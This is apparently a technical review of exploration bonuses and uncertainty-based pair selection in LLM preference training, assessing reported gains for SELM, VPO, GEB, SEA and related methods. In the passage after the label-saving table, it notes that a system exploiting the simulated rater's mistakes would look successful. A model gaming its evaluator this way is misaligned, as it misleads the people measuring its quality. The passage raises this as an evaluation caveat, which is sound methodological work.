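SELM's headline gains of 16.24 points for Zephyr and 11.75 for Llama-3 are measured against the starting models. Iterative DPO gained 14.18 and 10.25 points, 87% of SELM's gain for both models, which leaves 2.06 and 1.50 points attributable to the bonus. This lead appears only in the third iteration, and on Llama-3 it shrinks to 0.76 points if DPO stops at its best iteration.

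On MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, SELM's final lead was 0.15 points on Zephyr and 0.07 on Llama-3. Its average over six academic tests was 0.5 points higher on Zephyr and 0.2 higher on Llama-3. The AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores are averages over three runs, with no spread reported. Both of SELM's final leads on AlpacaEval are smaller than the differences between random seeds that Xie and colleagues warned about.

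The choice of $\alpha$ casts further doubt on the Llama-3 result. Zhang and colleagues considered four values and chose 0.001 for Zephyr and 0.0001 for Llama-3. In a separate test on Zephyr, SELM with $\alpha = 0.0001$ behaved much like plain iterative DPO. If the same is true of Llama-3, most of the 1.50 points must have another cause.

The bonus did change the Zephyr model. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, SELM gave both the preferred and the rejected responses a higher implied reward than DPO did. This is as expected if the bonus moves probability from the model's own answers to other text, but that text includes responses the raters disliked. A larger $\alpha$ also produced responses with higher PairRM scores, though PairRM had supplied the training labels. These measurements don't show whether SELM found responses that were rare under the starting model.

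VPO's results are weaker. Its best score, 22.53, is from its first iteration, when all the labelled responses came from the dataset or from a model trained without the bonus. By the third iteration, VPO is level with DPO on AlpacaEval and ahead by 0.15 on MT-Bench. Cen and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the new responses and reported the better checkpoint, which favours VPO in a comparison this close.

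A bonus that lowers the probability of sampled responses might also encourage longer ones, since adding words makes any response less probable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* found slightly longer answers with XPO than with DPO and suggested this explanation. SELM and VPO don't show the effect consistently. After three iterations on Zephyr, their answers were slightly shorter than DPO's, while on Llama-3 SELM's were slightly longer.

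VPO's other online experiment is closer to the online loop of Guo and colleagues. The policy was PaLM 2-XXS, a very small Google model, and the larger PaLM 2-XS labelled its TL;DR summaries over 5,000 training steps. Cen and colleagues used the policy's own rejected summaries as the calibration responses. They tried starting weights of 0.1 and 0.01 for the bonus and reduced the weight as training went on.

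VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's, especially with the larger weight, but ended higher. VPO also beat online DPO in direct comparisons at the end of training, and did better with the larger weight. Some early losses followed by a later gain are expected from optimism. But PaLM 2-XS was both the annotator and the judge, so the result shows that VPO learned this model's preferences better, and an independent judge might not find the same improvement.

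## The General Exploratory Bonus and the claim that earlier bonuses cancel out

SELM and VPO both favour reward models under which some policy could score highly. In their ICLR 2026 paper on the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), Li and colleagues argue that this idea fails. They claim that the bonus does not change the resulting policies under a KL penalty, and that it pulls the policy back towards the reference policy under several other penalties. Their proof concerns a version of the bonus that SELM, VPO and XPO do not use. If the result did apply to these methods as their developers run them, none of their small gains over iterative DPO could come from optimism.

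### A condition for optimism

Li and colleagues wanted a test for optimism that doesn't require measuring how uncertain each reward is. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bonus}}$ be the quantity that training tries to increase, and let $\pi_s$ be the combination of all the policies that have generated data so far. The bonus is optimistic if

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y \mid x)} \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{bonus}}}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)} \right) < 0$$

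The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the probability of a response. The condition requires this push to weaken as past policies produce the response more often. Nobody can compute $\pi_s$ directly, so the paper uses the reference policy instead.

In this notation, SELM and XPO add the term $-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log \pi(y)$. Its derivative with respect to $\pi$ is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, and differentiating that with respect to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives $-1/\pi$, which is negative, so the term passes the test. For example, if the current policy gives two responses a probability of 10% each, and the reference policy gives them 20% and 1%, the first derivatives are −2 and −0.1. Both are negative, but the probabilities have to sum to one, so the bonus favours the response with the less negative derivative, which is the one that is rarer under the reference policy.

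The condition uses rarity under the reference policy as a stand-in for uncertainty. A response the reference policy rarely writes still counts as unexplored after a hundred labels, unless the developer updates the reference policy between rounds. The condition also concerns only the direction in which the bonus pushes the policy. XPO's theorem bounds the number of labels needed to get near the optimum, but satisfying this condition doesn't imply such a bound.

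### What Lemma 3.1 proves

SELM and VPO both start from an objective that minimises $\mathcal{L}(r) - \kappa V(r)$, where $\kappa$ is the weight of the bonus and $V(r)$ is the best KL-regularised score available under the reward model $r$. According to Lemma 3.1, this objective, before either method corrects it, leads to the same set of policies as the plain preference loss.

Like SELM's derivation, the proof replaces $r$ with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This reduces $V(r)$ to $\beta \log 1 = 0$, so only the DPO loss remains.

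That replacement drops a constant. In full, $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c(x)$, where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$, and $c(x)$ equals the best score for the prompt. Since the preference loss doesn't depend on $c$, the objective splits into two unrelated parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_r) - \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x[c(x)]$$

The second part is the loophole that SELM and VPO close. The proof avoids it by setting $c$ to zero, even though the bonus is supposed to raise $c$. The conclusion about policies still holds, because for any fixed $c$ the best policy is the one that plain DPO would choose. The uncorrected bonus therefore does not encourage exploration.

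With bounded rewards, the uncorrected bonus would be counterproductive because it would pull the policy back to the reference policy, where it started. $V(r)$ is largest when every response has the maximum reward, and the best policy is then the reference policy.

### Whether the corrections already solve the problem

SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference policy's responses. With the same split, its bonus is

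$$V(r) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = c - \Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] + c\Big) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The constant cancels, but the remaining term is zero when the policy equals the reference policy and positive otherwise, so it does depend on the policy.

VPO requires the average reward over the calibration responses to be zero, so any rise in the average of $c$ must come with an equal fall in the average of $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. The optimiser therefore can't raise the average of $c$ without changing the policy. Cen and colleagues impose this condition only on average over prompts, which leaves the constant for a single prompt free, but this is enough because the bonus is also an average over prompts.

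The three-response example shows the difference. It sets $\beta = 1$, and its reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Two reward models both give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. The first gives C a reward of 0, so its best policy writes C 6% of the time, and the second gives C a reward of 3, so its best policy writes C 56% of the time. The lemma's choice of constant subtracts 0.52 from every reward in the first model and 1.28 from every reward in the second, which gives both a bonus of zero even though their best policies are very different. SELM's bonus is 0.12 for the first and 0.58 for the second, and adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change it.

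Li and colleagues say much the same in their appendix. They show that the term $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi]$ remains after SELM's subtraction, and they accept that the losses SELM, XPO and VPO use in practice are effective. In the main text, they list the implemented versions of all three methods as special cases of their framework. In their experiments, they treat the uncorrected bonus as a separate baseline, the "Failed Exploratory Bonus", which is plain DPO under the KL penalty. So the lemma explains why the correction is necessary, but it doesn't show that the published methods fail to explore.

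They also make a more specific objection to VPO, that its theory requires calibration responses with an average reward of zero, whereas its implementation uses rejected responses, which generally don't meet that condition. But Cen and colleagues point out that every policy corresponds to some reward function that meets it, since one can always shift the rewards until their average is zero. The implementation does differ from the theorem in another way, because the theorem assumes a fixed calibration distribution, while the model's rejected responses change as it trains. This weakens the guarantee but doesn't make the bonus cancel.

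VPO also fits the framework less well than the paper suggests. If the calibration distribution doesn't depend on the reference policy, VPO's push on a response is $-\pi_{\text{cal}}/\pi$, which doesn't vary with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The derivative in the optimism condition is then zero, when it should be negative. VPO meets the condition only if responses that are common under the reference policy are also common among the calibration responses.

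### Penalties other than KL

The critique has more force for other measures of distance, though it depends on the same choice of constant. One alternative is the forward KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which swaps the two policies in the usual formula. With $c$ set to zero, Li and colleagues find that the uncorrected bonus becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

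Its maximum is at $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it rewards the policy for staying at the reference. The same happens with a penalty based on the Hellinger distance. Theorem 3.3 extends the result to every penalty built from a function $f$ for which $x f''(x)$ is monotone. For the ordinary KL penalty, $x f''(x)$ equals 1 everywhere, but the proof needs it to change with $x$. The KL case is therefore neutral, and the paper's abstract overstates the result when it includes KL among the penalties that bias exploration towards common responses.

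Li and colleagues argue that SELM's subtraction can't carry over to these other penalties, because the rest of the expression vanishes only under KL. But the push away from the reference policy doesn't depend on KL, even though the simple formula does. The reference policy is one of the candidates in the maximum that defines $V(r)$, and its penalty is zero. So $V(r)$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$, with equality only when the reference policy is already the best one. After the subtraction, the bonus is therefore lowest when the policy hasn't moved.

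For forward KL, the subtracted version works out to

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1\Big]$$

This meets the optimism condition only for responses whose probability is less than twice their probability under the reference policy. So the subtraction stops the collapse towards the reference policy, but meeting the condition for every response requires a different design.

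### How GEB works

GEB changes the reward inside the bonus. In place of $r$, it uses a transformed reward $R$ that may also depend on the reference probability, while the policy update keeps the ordinary reward. Solving the inner maximisation and simplifying gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bonus}} = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,u f'(u) - f(u)\,\big]$$

Here the developer chooses $u$, a positive function of the two policies' probabilities. Theorem 4.2 gives the conditions $u$ must satisfy for the bonus to be optimistic. If $u$ depends only on the current policy, it is enough that $u$ falls as $\pi$ rises and stays above a constant that depends on the penalty. Li and colleagues test three choices, based on $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$.

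Under the KL penalty, $u f'(u) - f(u)$ reduces to $u$ minus a constant. With $u = 2 - \pi$, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \kappa\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\,\pi(y \mid x)\,]$$

This penalizes the policy for assigning probability to the reference policy's responses. The simplification replaces $\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u]$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u]$. Since $u$ lies between 1 and 2, this changes the size of the gradient by at most a factor of two and does not change its direction. Adding a constant to the rewards has no effect, because $u$ depends on the rewards only through the policy.

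The transformed reward here is $\beta \log(2 - \pi)$, which is highest for the responses the policy generates least often. This is quite different from optimism in the usual sense, because it isn't a favourable guess about how good those responses are.

Suppose, as in the XPO example, that the reference policy writes A with probability 0.90, B with 0.099 and C with 0.001. The penalty is $0.90\,\pi(A) + 0.099\,\pi(B) + 0.001\,\pi(C)$, which is about 0.82 when training starts from the reference policy. It would fall to 0.099 if the policy always wrote B and to 0.001 if it always wrote C. Unlike the exact bonus in SELM and XPO, this penalty pushes the policy from the first step. It is also bounded, whereas their logarithmic term can fall without limit as a response's probability approaches zero.

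If each response has its own parameter, however, gradient descent mostly raises B's probability. By the time A has lost 1% of its probability, B's has grown by about 9% and C's by about 4%, from 10 in 10,000 to 10.4. The penalty is lowest at C, but the first steps hardly increase the chance of sampling it.

### From the formula to the training run

These formulas cause numerical problems when $\pi$ is the probability of a language model's whole response. At a log-probability of −100, $\pi$ is below $10^{-43}$, so the penalty on $\pi$ has practically no gradient. Meanwhile, $1/\pi$ is above $10^{43}$, and a computer rounds $1-\pi$ to 1, where arctanh is infinite. In the mathematics experiment, Li and colleagues gave the three variants weights of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005. These weights suggest that the code uses a less extreme quantity, perhaps an average probability per token. If so, Theorem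 4.2 doesn't directly apply to their training, because it concerns the probability of a complete response.

The General Exploratory Bonus is also computed only on the rejected response in each pair, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred responses. The paper argues that this preserves optimism because rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. This reasoning seems backwards, because the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it acts on. If rejected responses were rarer, the bonus would discourage rare responses. There is also no obvious reason for them to be rarer, since the model generates both responses in a pair.

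In practice, GEB adds a term that penalizes the response the judge rejected, whereas the DPO loss constrains only the gap between the two responses. This change could raise scores even if the model found no new kind of response, so direct measurements are better evidence of exploration than scores are.

### Evidence that the model explores

The most favourable evidence is a small simulation with 1,000 possible responses, each with its own parameter. The reference policy rarely writes the best response. In each of 5,000 rounds, the policy generated 64 responses, which made 32 labelled pairs. Plain DPO settled on an inferior response without ever sampling the best one in 320,000 draws. All three GEB variants concentrated on the best response. The bonus clearly works in this simulation, but with only 1,000 options, typical probabilities are around 0.001, so the formulas avoid the numerical problems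 they have with long text.

Li and colleagues computed the log-probability, under the reference policy, of each response sampled in the last of three rounds of chat training with the KL penalty. Models trained with GEB produced more responses with a low reference probability than the DPO model did. This is consistent with more exploration, but longer responses or odd wording for familiar answers could also explain it.

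GPT-4 rated the responses from 0 (coherent) to 3 (meaningless) as a check for nonsense. Under KL, DPO scored 1.24 and the GEB variants scored 1.08, 1.32 and 1.19. GEB doesn't seem to make the text less coherent. However, an average above 1 for ordinary chat responses raises doubts about the scale.

Their diversity measure, distinct-n, is the share of all n-word sequences in a set of texts that are different from one another. For two-word sequences, the results were:

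| Method | Distinct-2 | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2700 | – |
| GEB, penalty on $\pi$ | 0.2694 | −0.2% |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 0.2738 | +1.4% |
| GEB, arctanh | 0.2730 | +1.1% |

The penalty on $\pi$ didn't increase diversity by this measure, and the other two barely did. Distinct-n measures variety in wording, so it could miss a new line of reasoning expressed in common phrases. Still, these numbers give little support to the claim that GEB makes responses qualitatively more diverse.

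### The test on hard mathematics

Math problems allow a more demanding test because a program can check the answers and an experimenter can pick problems the starting model tends to get wrong. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, try each of the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO-MATH twice. They removed the 5,000 or so it solved at least once and trained on the remaining 12,000. Each training pair had one correct and one wrong response.

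Pass@16 is the share of test problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. Averaged over the benchmarks, it was 56.94% for DPO and between 61.87% and 62.75% for the GEB variants, a gain of 4.9 to 5.8 percentage points. This is a larger effect than SELM, VPO or XPO showed on chat benchmarks, and it appears on problems whose correct answers are less common, as the exploration hypothesis predicts.

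The paper also reports a gain of "more than 6%" on two of the benchmarks, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. If this means percentage points, it is larger than any variant's average gain, so it isn't a fair summary of the whole experiment. If it means relative improvement, it is below the average, since mean scores were 8.7% to 10.2% higher than DPO's. AIME 2025, a competition for strong American high-school students, has only 30 problems, so a 6-point gain there means solving about two more problems.

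Failing twice is also a weak sign that correct answers are rare. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 64% chance of passing the filter, and one that it solves 30% of the time has a 49% chance. The training set therefore probably contains many problems that the model would have solved with a few more samples. Since every pair needs a correct response, a problem can't contribute to training until the model has solved it. The bonus can help with the hardest problems only if training on easier ones makes a first correct answer more likely.

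A model can also raise its pass@16 without finding solutions that were previously out of reach. If all test problems were equally hard, a rise in the success rate of a single answer from 5.1% to 6.0% would be enough to explain the largest average gain. Real problems vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate, but a 5% success rate is far above the one-in-a-million rate at which deliberate exploration is necessary under the theory. The bonus may have kept the model from concentrating on a few wrong answers, which would make a correct answer in 16 attempts more likely without teaching the model any new way to solve the problems.

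## Choosing which responses to label by the reward model's uncertainty

Unlike XPO, SELM, VPO and GEB, which act through the training loss, some methods explicitly estimate how uncertain a reward estimate is. They generate many candidate responses to a prompt, choose the pair that would be most useful to compare, and request a label for only that pair. This makes sense when labels cost much more than generated text, as they do with human raters.

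### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, which doesn't show whether the model learned from hundreds of labels for similar responses or from none. An epistemic neural network (ENN) has an extra input $z$, and its score $r(x,y \mid z)$ varies with $z$ where the labels don't determine the reward. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that more data would remove. If raters split evenly over two jokes because their tastes differ, more labels won't change the 50% preference rate, and a well-trained ENN should stop treating that pair as epistemically uncertain.

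The simplest ENN is an ensemble of small networks, called heads, on top of one language model. The value of $z$ selects the head. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used ten heads that started from different random weights $\tilde\theta$ and minimised

$$\lambda\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\| + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta \mid z)\big]$$

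where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The labels pull the heads together on familiar kinds of response, while the first term keeps them near their different starting points elsewhere. The spread of their scores then indicates how much the labels leave open.

After 40,000 labels, this ensemble and an ordinary reward model predicted single labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly. For example, suppose raters prefer either short answers or detailed ones, and the labels so far don't show which. The best prediction for any new label is 50%, but the new labels should be consistent with one another. An ensemble with half its heads predicting each preference captures this consistency, while a single model that predicts 50% for every pair treats the labels as independent.

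### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933, draws one plausible reward function at random and acts as if it were true. A preference label needs two responses, so double Thompson sampling makes two draws:

1. Generate a set of candidate responses to the prompt.
2. Pick a head at random and take the candidate it scores highest.
3. Pick a head at random again and take its highest-scoring candidate. If this is the same response, try again, up to 30 times, and then choose the second response at random.
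4. Ask the judge to compare the two responses, and update all the heads.

Suppose there are four candidates and two heads:

| Candidate | Score from head 1 | Score from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| C | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| D | −4.0 | −1.0 |

Head 1 picks A and head 2 picks B, so the judge compares A with B. Head 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and head 2 predicts 27%. The label therefore gives evidence about which head is right about the best response.

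Another rule, infomax, selects the pair whose predicted result varies most across the heads. In this example it would compare C with D, because head 1 gives C a 95% chance of winning and head 2 gives it 5%. That label would be very informative about C and D, but the two heads already score both responses well below A and B.

Double Thompson sampling can also select a response that only a minority of heads score highest. If nine heads out of ten score A highest and one scores B highest, the repeated draws in step 3 pair A with B at least 96% of the time.

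### A tenfold saving with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, write 100 candidate responses to each prompt. The prompts came from a dataset of requests for help published by Anthropic. The rater was simulated by a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference data. It chose between responses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so on average it would give the same answer to the same question twice only 62% of the time.

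They compared double Thompson sampling and infomax with passive sampling from Gemini Nano and with Boltzmann exploration, which uses an ordinary reward model and tends to choose candidates with high scores. Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five runs. It matched the performance that passive sampling reached with 30,000 labels using about a tenth as many. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule they found that didn't use uncertainty, but it did much worse than double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling, as one would expect if it kept using labels on responses that were already unlikely to be the best.

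One prompt illustrates why the uncertainty estimate helps. The simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time, and both Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling at some point predicted the wrong winner. The ensemble's range of predictions still included the right answer, so double Thompson sampling kept testing and corrected the mistake, while Boltzmann exploration did not.

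Using fewer labels this way requires generating more text. Passive sampling with 30,000 labels uses 60,000 responses, whereas generating 100 candidates for each of 3,000 labels uses 300,000. Foster and colleagues make this distinction between labels and samples in their theory. With human raters, generating more responses to save labels is usually worthwhile.

Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only the reward heads, so an unchanged Gemini Nano wrote every candidate response. To measure performance, they drew 100 new responses from Gemini Nano and kept the one with the highest learned reward. This can raise any response's probability by at most a factor of 100. In the two-response problem at $\beta = 0.01$, where the reference policy writes the better response about 4 times in a million, a set of 100 candidates would contain it for only one prompt in about 2,700. The experiment therefore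 measures how few labels a system needs to learn which of the base model's own responses people prefer, and can't show discovery beyond the base model's support.

The paper's introduction describes a more ambitious process, in which a model might generate millions or billions of ideas, one of them ingenious, and enough feedback could identify that idea and let the model build on it. The experiment tests only the identification step, with 100 candidates, because building on the idea would require training the model.

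### SEA: updating the language model too

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, added that training. Their system, SEA, repeats these steps:

1. The current policy writes 20 responses to a prompt.
2. A randomly chosen head picks the response it scores highest.
3. The second response is the one whose chance of beating the first varies most across the heads.
4. The judge labels the pair. The label updates the heads, and the pair also trains the policy through DPO or a similar loss.
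5. After the first 1,000 samples, about 30% of the policy's training pairs get their labels from a randomly chosen head instead of the judge.

The paper calls the 20 heads, which sit on top of a frozen 0.4-billion-parameter network, an epistemic reward model. Ideally, steps 2 and 3 would search every possible text, but this is impossible, so SEA searches only text the current policy has written. The paper calls this policy-guided search. Step 5 is mixed preference learning.

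The variance rule in step 3 suits paid annotators, who don't mind seeing a poor response. For a live product where users supply the labels, Liu and colleagues instead use double Thompson sampling, so that both responses are likely to be good. In their tests, double Thompson sampling produced the best responses during data collection, but the variance rule produced the best final model. They suggest that the model learns little from DPO training when the two responses are similarly good.

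The main experiments used the TL;DR summarisation task, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a budget of 50,000 labels. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model acted as the judge. SEA beat both offline and plain online training at every model size and with each of three losses. With DPO, it reached the same win rates as plain online DPO using a fifth to a half as many labels.

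Liu and colleagues reran two other exploration methods in the same system. XPO improved slightly on plain online DPO at 1 billion parameters but did worse than it at the larger sizes. Active Preference Learning (APL), a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues that selects pairs using the policy's own implied rewards, needed far fewer labels than online DPO at 1 billion parameters but performed almost the same at 6.9 billion. SEA beat both methods. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as judge, SEA still came first, but the order of the two baselines reversed, with XPO ahead of online DPO and APL behind it. With three runs per setting, the order of the two baselines seems too unstable to support a general conclusion, though SEA's lead is more consistent.

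Liu and colleagues ran all their ablations with the 1-billion-parameter model and DPO. Choosing pairs with the ensemble worked better than passive sampling, and adding the head-labelled pairs improved the result further. The order was the same when the system answered by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. They also tested a version that trained the heads but left the language model fixed, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done. This version stopped improving once the heads had converged, because better rewards could no longer compensate for the fixed set of responses.

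This plateau is evidence that changing the model's responses matters, but it doesn't show whether SEA found rare ones. Writing 20 candidates per prompt instead of two makes a rare response about ten times as likely to appear. In a run of 50,000 prompts, a kind of response with a probability of 0.0001 would appear about 100 times instead of 10, even if its probability never rose. SEA can then send those responses to the judge if at least one head gives them a high score. Steps 1 to 4 don't make the model more likely to write such responses.

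Mixed preference learning does have that effect. It trains the policy towards responses that an individual head scores highly, before any judge has confirmed the score, which resembles the optimism in XPO. But it also gives SEA more training pairs per real label, about 1.4 if 30% of the pairs need no judge, so part of the saving in labels may come from the additional updates. Liu and colleagues did not report how rare SEA's new responses were under the starting model.

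### AE-Borda-DPO: choosing prompts as well

Some prompts are also more worth labelling than others. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria et al., 2023) presents AE-Borda-DPO, a method that chooses both the prompt and the responses to label. It estimates each response's Borda score, which is its chance of beating a random response from the initial model. It gets a range for each score by running the policy several times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

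For each prompt in a large batch, the method finds the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit among the sampled responses. A label is more valuable when these are far apart, such as 0.80 and 0.40, than when they are close, such as 0.90 and 0.85, because the quality of the best response is less certain. The method keeps the prompts with the largest gaps between the two limits. For each one, it pairs the response that has the highest upper limit with a random response, gets a label, and updates the policy with DPO.

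Mehta and colleagues prove that, for a simpler version of the method with smooth reward functions, the shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels. The proof needs reliable confidence limits and a search over all actions, so it doesn't carry over to the dropout method for language models.

A later revision of the paper tests the method on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the rater and GPT-4o as the final judge. AE-Borda-DPO beat DPO with randomly chosen prompts and responses, mainly late in training, and the paper reports gains of over 13% in some cases. It also acknowledges that the results were noisy and that limited resources allowed few repeated runs. As in SEA, the policy changes during training, but the comparison again measures performance for a given number of labels, not how rare the responses are.

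### The 2026 results from Google DeepMind

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by several members of the Gemini Nano team, describes a larger system that updates the language model as well as the reward model. It uses Gemma 9B, an open Google model, as the policy and 200,000 varied prompts. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, and the infomax rule selects the pair whose result is most uncertain according to an ensemble of 100 heads. The system updates both models after every 64 labels.

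In one example from the paper, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The rule selects "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative pair. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. Ordinary sampling often wastes labels on such near-duplicates, as in the two-response problem. Infomax avoids this if the 16 responses include a meaningfully different answer.

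With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. From fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues project that one million labels would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold gain. Unlike the measured tenfold gain, this figure is extrapolated well beyond the data. For it to hold, a 50-fold increase in the full method's labels must improve the win rate as much as a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels. In the formula they fitted, this means that the full method's exponent is about 2.2 times the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million labels would be about 230-fold.

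Even the tenfold figure doesn't measure exploration alone. The paper's "offline" method collects all its labels on the initial model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy on fresh samples scored by that model. It therefore already uses new responses, but has no new labels on them. The full method adds those labels, the infomax selection and several changes to the training. One is an "affirmative nudge", a small constant that raises the training signal for every sampled response and prevents the late collapse the paper reports in earlier online methods. The online methods also train the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, whereas the offline one uses random pairs.

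Asghari and colleagues also tested online training with randomly chosen pairs. It did much better than offline training, and infomax, which chooses pairs by uncertainty, did better still. This is evidence that choosing pairs this way helps, but the tenfold saving also includes the gain from ordinary online training.

None of these label-saving results comes from live human raters:

| Study | Language model updated | Source of labels | Compared with | Label saving |
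|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | No | Gemini Pro reward model | Passive sampling | About 10 times |
| Liu and colleagues, SEA | Yes | 8B reward model; GPT-4o-mini in one test | Online DPO | 2 to 5 times |
| Asghari and colleagues | Yes | Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model | Labels on the initial model only | Over 10 times |

All three studies simulated raters with reward models that were trained on preference data and were larger than the models that had to predict their labels, which makes the task more realistic. But in each main experiment the same simulator supplied the labels and scored the final responses, so a system that exploited the simulator's mistakes would look successful. Real raters are also likely to be inconsistent in ways that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't capture.

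### When the most uncertain pair is a poor training pair

Labeling a pair of responses can improve a reward model or train a policy directly, and the best pair for one purpose may be bad for the other. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this by building preference datasets from a pool of 30 open language models. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two responses from the pool, and a large language model judged them. The researchers then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

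The DPO column below shows the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks. The last column shows the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models rank responses. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
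| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling, the rules that did well in the Google studies, produced worse DPO models than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling identified good responses but often paired two strong ones, which left DPO with little contrast to learn from. Liu and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for their results with double Thompson sampling. The Google systems avoid the problem because they don't rely on the labelled pair to train the policy. The first used its labels only to train the reward heads, and the 2026 system also trains its policy on other pairs that the reward model ranks.

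Melikidze and colleagues' own rules are designed to select pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the best response according to one random draw with the worst according to another. In the four-candidate example, it might pair A with C. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO models than 60,000 random pairs.

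The method in the last row of the table produced the best DPO model without a judge or an ensemble. It always treats the response from a large Qwen model as better than the response from a small one. A large gap in quality, rather than uncertainty estimates, therefore seems to explain most of the DPO gain. The uncertainty-based rules have a clearer advantage for reward models, and they also performed better when the researchers replaced DPO with two other training losses.

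*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, labeling pairs with small reward differences because they are the most informative. The two recommendations can both be right because estimating rewards and training a policy are different uses of a label. Near-ties are best for estimating rewards precisely, because the Bradley-Terry curve is flat where one response nearly always wins. But when the judge picks the worse response, DPO trains the policy in the wrong direction, and this happens 45% of the time at a reward gap of 0.2, compared with 5% at a gap of 3.

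*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of algorithms that also combine the two goals, maximising expected reward plus the information a label would provide. For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the paper's bound on the total shortfall grows as $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$. In text generation, every partial response is a separate state, so $S$ is enormous and this version of the bound is too loose to be informative for a language model.

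Selection may also help little when all the candidates come from one well-trained model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a form of APL with random selection in online DPO, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. This form of APL selects the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long.

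APL did help in one unstable case. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness data, random selection sometimes severely reduced its general ability. Under one of the judges, scores on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points, while APL kept them almost unchanged. The benefit was much smaller for the other models.

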